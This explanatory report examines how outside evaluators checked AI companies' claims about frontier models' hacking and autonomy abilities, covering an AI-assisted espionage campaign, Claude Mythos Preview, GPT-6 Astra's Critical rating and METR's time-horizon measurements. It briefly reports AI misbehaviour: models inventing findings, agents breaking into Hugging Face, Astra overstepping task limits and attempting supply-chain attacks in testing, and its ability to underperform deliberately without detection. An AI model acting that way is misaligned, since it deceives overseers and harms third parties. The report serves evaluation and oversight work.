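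Other critics objected that nobody could check the account. Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other organisations find the same attacker in their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or what ordinary tools could have done without AI.

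Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open models itself, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare governments into regulating such models out of existence. The Stack, which reported his remarks, added that Anthropic's head of security had claimed in 2024 that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities, but that the model appeared to have made up both the flaw and its fix.

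These objections are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentage, but they do less to undermine the central claim that a group used a commercial model for much of the work of breaking into real organisations. Several critics accepted that claim. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results also makes the account more believable, because it weakens the company's most dramatic conclusion.

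### Whether AISI was ahead

AISI announced its expert-level result in December 2025, about two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High, but the two judgements were not comparable. To count as High, a model must remove a bottleneck that limits real attackers. AISI's milestone required only that a model complete a task of a certain difficulty in an isolated exercise, where the tester has already chosen a system with a weakness, no defender reacts, and a failed attempt has no consequences.

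Completing an expert-level exercise was therefore easier than reaching a company's threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved several professional-level challenges but failed most of them, and OpenAI would not give a model a High rating based on capture-the-flag results alone. AISI's own range results supported the companies' conclusion that their models were below the thresholds, because models that could not get through the later stages of a simulated attack were unlikely to automate whole attacks on well-defended organisations. AISI and the companies mostly agreed about what the models of 2025 could do, even though "expert-level" and "below High" sound contradictory.

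The espionage campaign is a stronger argument that the companies were slow. In December, OpenAI described a High model as one that could either attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Claude had arguably done the second in September. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If one operator did it with Claude, the labour needed fell tenfold, which matches the reduction in Google DeepMind's threshold, though this doesn't count the people who built the software. Yet five days after Anthropic published its account, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High.

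OpenAI could answer that its formal definition of High was stricter than its December summary. The attackers had used mostly standard tools, succeeded against only a few targets and needed people to check Claude's findings, so the campaign did not show that a model could automate an operation from start to finish. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on applying the formal definition. The campaign also involved a different company's model. The best evidence that the verdicts lagged behind what models could do came from a developer's own monitoring, before AISI published its results.

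The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may still have contributed more than its publication dates suggest. Until its December report, it had shared its findings mainly with governments and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The companies may have known about the expert-level result for months, and it may have influenced their warnings. The public lacked this access, and AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time also remained internal. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI's published estimate was still eight months.

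## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a developer's claim of a leap in hacking ability is tested

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company claimed a "leap" in hacking skills and wrote that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

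Anthropic still had no hacking threshold to apply, so it limited access to the model. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million to cover the cost. It wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers could get similar models. It also needed time to develop safeguards against the most dangerous uses, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model.

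### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program, such as a missing check on how much data the program accepts. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, for example to run the attacker's own code on someone else's computer. Writing an exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw, because browsers and operating systems have protections meant to stop a single mistake from giving an attacker control. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at both finding flaws and writing exploits.

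The company's evidence was stronger for exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a remote computer, and had a working exploit the next morning.

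The improvement in finding flaws looked smaller. Carlini and colleagues ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the resulting crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. At the top level, where an attacker fully controls what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten.

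Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some of its reports, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. A hash alone doesn't show that a flaw is real, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company wrote the report before publishing the hash.

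Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases they agreed exactly with its rating of the flaw's severity. The company estimated that more than a thousand of the remaining findings would be critical if this held for them too. But it had sent the contractors the findings that looked most severe, so the sample may not represent the rest.

The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, but could not exploit any of them from another computer. It succeeded only when it already had an ordinary user's access to the machine.

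### AISI's tests of two versions

AISI tested the model before deployment and published its results in April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

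The model failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked common security software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI had also given it access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

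On the other hand, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and the model was still making progress at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might have got further.

In May, the UK AI Security Institute reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, the one Anthropic had given its partners. It also reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

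| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

Someone who compared GPT-5.5 only with the earlier version of Mythos Preview could reasonably have thought the two were equally good, because they completed "The Last Ones" equally often. The partners' version completed it twice as often, but with only ten attempts per model, chance could explain the difference. If two equally capable models completed the range nine times in a combined twenty attempts, they would differ by at least 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. These counts alone aren't enough to show that the partners' version was better than GPT-5.5, or even better than the earlier version.

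AISI's shorter hacking tasks could not settle the question either. Six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Both models were well above the trend AISI estimated in February, but the tasks were too easy to show how far above.

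### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI looked for a larger difference by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model writes exploits. Such an index can place models on the same scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Epoch AI then compared each model's score with the linear trend since early 2025.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) put the partners' version about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this capable would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The overlap between the two intervals is weaker evidence that the models were equal than it seems, because both estimates depend on the same trend line, and an error in that line would shift them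 in the same direction.

Epoch AI attributed much of the dispute to people comparing different things. Some benchmark results came from the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used the stronger version but relied on saturated tests such as CyberGym, where a model must crash a program using a known flaw. A model that can only crash the program may score the same on such a test as one that can take it over.

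*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on two harder benchmarks that appeared after the announcement. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed program and the patch that fixed it, so it does not have to find the flaw. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. Only one other model did this, on two flaws, and it needed a proprietary set-up.

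ExploitGym has 898 old flaws and gives the model two hours for each. With some protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, only 17% of the total, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. ExploitGym estimates that 60–70% of the flaws were exploitable under these conditions, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate at about 27% of the exploitable cases.

Epoch AI's result is not fully independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges, and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own test of stealing simulated funds from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic ran the model on all but AISI's ranges. It gave the complete ExploitBench transcripts to the academics who had built that test, and they verified the results. The scoring was also automatic, which left little room for generous marking.

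The SCONE-bench figure is weaker evidence. Epoch AI describes a test of 405 programs, but the 100% score it reports for Mythos Preview seems to come from Anthropic's updated test, which has only 12. If the other models' scores come from the larger set, they are not directly comparable. The model's lead on ExploitBench is large enough to support the claim of better exploit-writing without this figure.

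### The curl scan

The best-known evidence against Anthropic's claim came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on every smartphone. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), described a scan of about 178,000 lines of code that someone with access to the model had run for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug.

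Stenberg had seen other AI tools do at least as well. In the previous eight to ten months they had led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He thought Mythos Preview might be slightly better than those tools, but called the hype around it "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that the model might do better on other programs.

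Curl still had plenty of flaws after Mythos Preview scanned it. A later release fixed 18 that a community effort had found since the scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One had been in the code since 2001, so Mythos Preview could have found it. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, found that one and several others. These findings count against a common defence of the model, that curl had few flaws left because it is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. They also count against Epoch AI's similar conclusion that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

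The scan may still have understated what the model could do. Stenberg received the results of an initial scan, whereas Anthropic had run the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, at a cost of almost $20,000. Those runs produced the best-known finding in Anthropic's announcement, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

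Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects later found a high-severity flaw in curl. Stenberg described it in *curl on OSS-Scanner* as one of the worst in a long time. In November, the service reported 45 more vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed most of the others as ordinary bugs. Stenberg did not think Anthropic had disclosed which model the service used, so neither result can count for or against Mythos Preview.

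### Small models and larger budgets

AISLE also tried to show that much cheaper models could find the same flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the code from the operating system FreeBSD that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight noticed the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. One of the eight worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw in full, after a prompt that hinted at where to look.

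A reader then pointed out that one of these models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested this and found that most of the models did the same. The smallest model called the repaired code vulnerable in all three runs, so its success on the original code is almost no evidence that it can find flaws. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

AISLE's *System Over Model* answered another objection, that a real search does not begin with the right piece of code. The company built a simple scanner that searched whole programs, and small models using it detected the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, told Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models to look for vulnerabilities in the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, but none identified either one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester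 (someone hired to break into systems to expose their weaknesses), describes this experiment and notes that AISLE did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw with its scanner.

These results suggest that the software around a model matters a great deal, and that with good software a cheap model can find a fairly simple flaw. They do not show that cheap models could have made all of Anthropic's discoveries. AISLE also asked its models only to reason about exploits, not to build them. Fort accepted that writing exploits might depend more on having one of the most capable models.

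Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to partners, but also with a large increase in spending on the search for flaws, so the count alone cannot show how much of the rise was due to the model.

The Firefox results are somewhat better evidence for the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in the browser in April, and 271 of those fixes were attributable to Mythos Preview, according to the penetration tester's essay. Anthropic had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 and reported 112 bugs, so Mythos Preview was finding flaws that an earlier search had missed. It is still impossible to say whether Opus 4.6 would have found them with a larger budget, because it is not known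 how much Anthropic and Mozilla spent on each search.

### Which claims held up

The security company XBOW, which Anthropic had given early access, came closest to a direct comparison. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) called the model "a major advance" in finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also found nearly 11 flaws for each one it missed, compared with about 7.5 for GPT-5.5. That means it found about 92% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 about 88%, a modest lead.

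Cost reduced that lead further. Mythos Preview was expected to cost five times as much to use as an Opus model, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Cost also matters in Anthropic's own test, where Mythos Preview caused about twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of runs. If both models used similar amounts of text per run, the same money would have paid for about five times as many runs of Opus 4.6. Repeated runs find many of the same flaws again, so Opus 4.6 would not necessarily have won, but it could have closed much of the gap.

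Companies that tested the model also disagreed about how well it judged its own findings. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. XBOW found that it was less impressive at validating exploits and sometimes overstated flaws' practical importance, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The companies Axios covered consistently got the best results when experienced researchers checked the output. Anthropic had shown that an untrained engineer could get a working exploit from the model, but an organisation with hundreds of reported flaws still needed experts to sort them.

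Outsiders confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, and better than GPT-5.5. AISI found a clear improvement in hacking generally in April. The stronger evidence on exploits came on 22 May, about six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and Epoch AI's index followed almost three weeks later. Outside confirmation took this long mainly because the public tests available in April were not hard enough to measure the improvement. The evidence for a similar leap in finding flaws is much weaker. Mythos Preview was probably better than its predecessors at finding flaws in a single attempt, but nobody has published a test showing how many more it finds for the same money.

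## GPT-6 Astra, September to December 2026: a Critical rating and its outside test

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had two thresholds for hacking, High and, above it, Critical. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, at High. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened (set up to resist attack) critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

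### From a doubt to a rating

OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the doubt had immediate effects. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model was used with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

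The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of Astra's possible Critical rating and the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it linked the two-week pause only to the break-in, in which Astra had played no part, so the threshold explains only part of the delay to Astra.

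On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

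On 17 November, OpenAI gave the same Critical rating for hacking ability to its next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which is from its cheaper line. Sol received the rating only eleven weeks after OpenAI's first Critical model did.

### What OpenAI showed

OpenAI based the September rating on automated tests and on assessments led by security experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of old flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 component on which Mythos Preview had run its own code in 21 of 41 cases. Those flaws are public and their solutions may have been in a model's training data, so OpenAI assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. On this set, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text.

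During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. This matters more for the rating than the perfect score does, because the first Critical condition concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench gives the model a known one.

The experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. It got past the browser barrier meant to keep malicious pages away from the rest of the computer, and it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system.

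These results are serious but fall somewhat short of the first condition as written. The condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described attacks on only a few. It also requires the model to work without human intervention, while OpenAI's announcement makes the weaker claim that Astra worked "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI did not say how much help the experts gave or which condition it thought Astra had met, though its description is closer to the first.

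The first news reports could add little to this, because the threshold, the tests and the verdict had all come from OpenAI. Axios presented the rating as the company's own designation. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding mentioned independent tests that had found the model overstepping the limits of its tasks, as well as gaps in monitoring. Those findings concern the model's behaviour rather than its skill at hacking.

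### Irregular's early test

One outside company, Irregular, had measured that skill. It had tested earlier models for OpenAI and also worked with OpenAI on Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was online by 6 September. The paper's main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws in them, so a model often has to find a new one. No other published outside test of Astra comes as close to measuring the first Critical condition.

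Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. For the browser challenge, however, Irregular had switched off a type of protective barrier that Astra overcame in OpenAI's own assessment.

Irregular sorts the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, but none of the Elite, the top group. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels only roughly indicate how difficult a challenge is for a model. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

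Irregular did not say that OpenAI's rating was wrong, although its finding seems to contradict the rating, because both Critical conditions refer to hardened systems. Neither company has published a definition that would show whether "fully hardened" means more than "hardened". Another tester may also get better results from the same model. OpenAI's experts had already watched Astra break a hardened browser, but the failures in Irregular's tests cast doubt on whether it could do the same to *many* hardened systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about failures, which is that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI told it to. Irregular reported no sign of deliberate underperformance.

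Astra did much better on Irregular's longer exercises. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, and at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

### Zero Energy

AISI had to build a harder cyber range before it could test the claim, because Mythos Preview had already completed both ranges in AISI's spring reports. The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the computer network of an invented company that produces sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending their networks, reviewed the design. The work took five months.

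The designers of AISI's earlier ranges put a weak route in them for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no such route. To solve it, a model must find a weakness that the designers left by accident.

AISI published the results on 1 December:

| Model | OpenAI's rating for hacking | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
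|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and some reports compared those five hours with the five months of human work. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out, this compares passing a test with building one. It does not compare AI with human attackers.

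Twelve successes in twelve attempts are enough to show that the model was reliable on this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. But every attempt was on the same network, so AISI cannot tell from this sample of one how often the model would succeed on other networks.

Both models that OpenAI rated Critical succeeded every time, and the model it rated High never did. This is useful evidence that OpenAI was right to treat Astra as a large step beyond its predecessor. It is weaker evidence about where the threshold between High and Critical lies, because a test can separate two models that are on the same side of it. AISI also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

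### How well the result fits the definition

AISI said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the second condition, which covers new attacks carried out from start to finish. OpenAI's own published evidence had mostly concerned the first condition, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Because AISI reached the same rating through different tests, the agreement is more convincing, but AISI has not confirmed OpenAI's claim about the first condition.

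Whether Zero Energy satisfies the second condition depends on several of the condition's words, including "end-to-end". A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI accepted that they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The models therefore did not have to break in from outside, which is the first stage of most real attacks. Real companies make configuration mistakes too, so the error did not necessarily make the network unrealistic, but it left part of the condition untested. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

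Whether Zero Energy counts as "hardened" is less clear. It had automated security controls and followed many recommended practices, but nobody was watching the network and responding. The range therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage against a working security team. Irregular's results suggest that this omission matters. On its tasks about evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, while three older OpenAI models had scored 52% or 53% in February. If Irregular's tasks have stayed much the same, OpenAI's models have become far better at breaking into systems this year but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

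The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder.

The evidence is stronger for the "novel" part of OpenAI's definition. AISI reported that both Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", a behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, and the designers had not planted a route for them to follow. However, OpenAI's definition does not make clear whether an attack must be new to the security profession or only to the network being attacked.

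AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled, so its results are not a reliable description of the public product. This doesn't undermine the rating, which concerns what a model can do before the company restrains it. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want wider access.

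AISI's statement is fair if "support" means that the results make the rating more likely to be correct. The results do not prove that the models meet the second condition, mainly because of the foothold and the absence of defenders. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing a test shows only that a model can do at least that much.

### Why AISI was surprised

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". In Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the news agency AFP described AISI as caught off guard by the speed of progress. OpenAI had declared GPT-6 Astra Critical ten weeks before AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, but AISI may have formed its expectation earlier. If it completed the range shortly before those tests, it must have begun the design around June,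 before OpenAI's first warning.

The surprise is more informative about testing than about OpenAI's rating. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy range, but even on its first use, success rates could not distinguish the two best models. They differed only in speed and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and about 60% cheaper. AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly this year and sees no evidence that progress is slowing. It intends to test other companies' models too, but for now nobody can compare them with OpenAI's on Zero Energy.

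### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. The agency also expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks, which fits Irregular's findings on evasion, although detection only helps organisations that have someone ready to respond.

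A week earlier, the agency had reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explained that the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. These criminals were getting faster at familiar attacks with weaker models, while AISI had shown what the strongest could do without safeguards.

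The NCSC expects that gap to close. AISI's work suggests that models with downloadable weights trail the best models by four to six months. At that pace, models comparable to GPT-6 Astra would be available for anyone to download between January and March 2027, though the NCSC said only that this would probably happen during 2027. OpenAI's refusals and vetting would then offer no protection, because people who run such a model themselves can remove its safeguards. The median cost of $168 per successful attack would not deter many criminals.

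The agency advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, retire old ones that nobody can patch or monitor, and install security updates within hours rather than days. It also told them that any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

### A delay of three months

AISI published its support for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating 91 days after OpenAI declared it, and 116 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out that rating. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI published its support only 14 days after OpenAI announced the rating. It had tested that model from 10 to 13 November, finishing four days before the announcement.

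If AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time as its successor, 73 of the 91 days between OpenAI's declaration and the published result passed before testing ended, so faster publication would have helped only a little. AISI needed a range hard enough to provide evidence about the Critical threshold, and it could not have built one in the 25 days between OpenAI's warning and declaration.

The delay did not come from any disagreement between AISI and OpenAI. Irregular came closest to disagreeing, and it published within five days of the declaration, so an outside view was available in September: Astra was far better than its predecessor but had not broken into fully hardened targets. No outside body backed the rating itself until December, by which time OpenAI had made GPT-6 Astra widely available and released two more Critical models.

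## Autonomy and AI research: METR's measurements beside the companies' own verdicts

AISI could support OpenAI's Critical rating by building a network and letting a model attack it. Nobody can build a similar test for the AI research thresholds, because most of them depend on how fast a whole company progresses. From March 2025, the closest outside evidence came from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. In the second half of 2026, METR also examined Anthropic's internal data. It published its findings on 5 November, five days before Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold.

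### How METR calculates a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity are paid to do each task as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. It then gives a model six separate attempts at every task, and people review suspicious runs for cheating.

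Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. One way of writing it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an invented model attempts equal numbers of tasks at four lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | Share the model solved | Fitted curve |
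|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 18% | 20% |

The best fit has h at four hours and b at 1, which simplifies the formula to 4/(4 + t). The model's time horizon is therefore four hours. It solved slightly more than half of the four-hour tasks, but the curve is fitted to the results at every length. Its horizon at 80% reliability is one hour, since 4/(4 + 1) is 0.8. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found about the same fourfold gap in METR's early results.

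A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a four-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

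### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons (METR, 2026). The table below adds a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in a personal post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

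| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the set. When a model seldom fails, its estimated success rate falls to 50% only at lengths where METR has few tasks, so a handful of results determine the estimate. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

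METR then built harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is about half the one METR reported in March 2025, but it does not show that progress sped up during 2026. In January, METR had estimated a shorter doubling time, 89 days, for the period since the start of 2024. The older set of tasks had given 109 days for the same period, so a change of tasks can move the estimate by about as much as the difference between January and November.

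*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves varied more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people could more than double or halve them. These results suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, including the 27-hour one.

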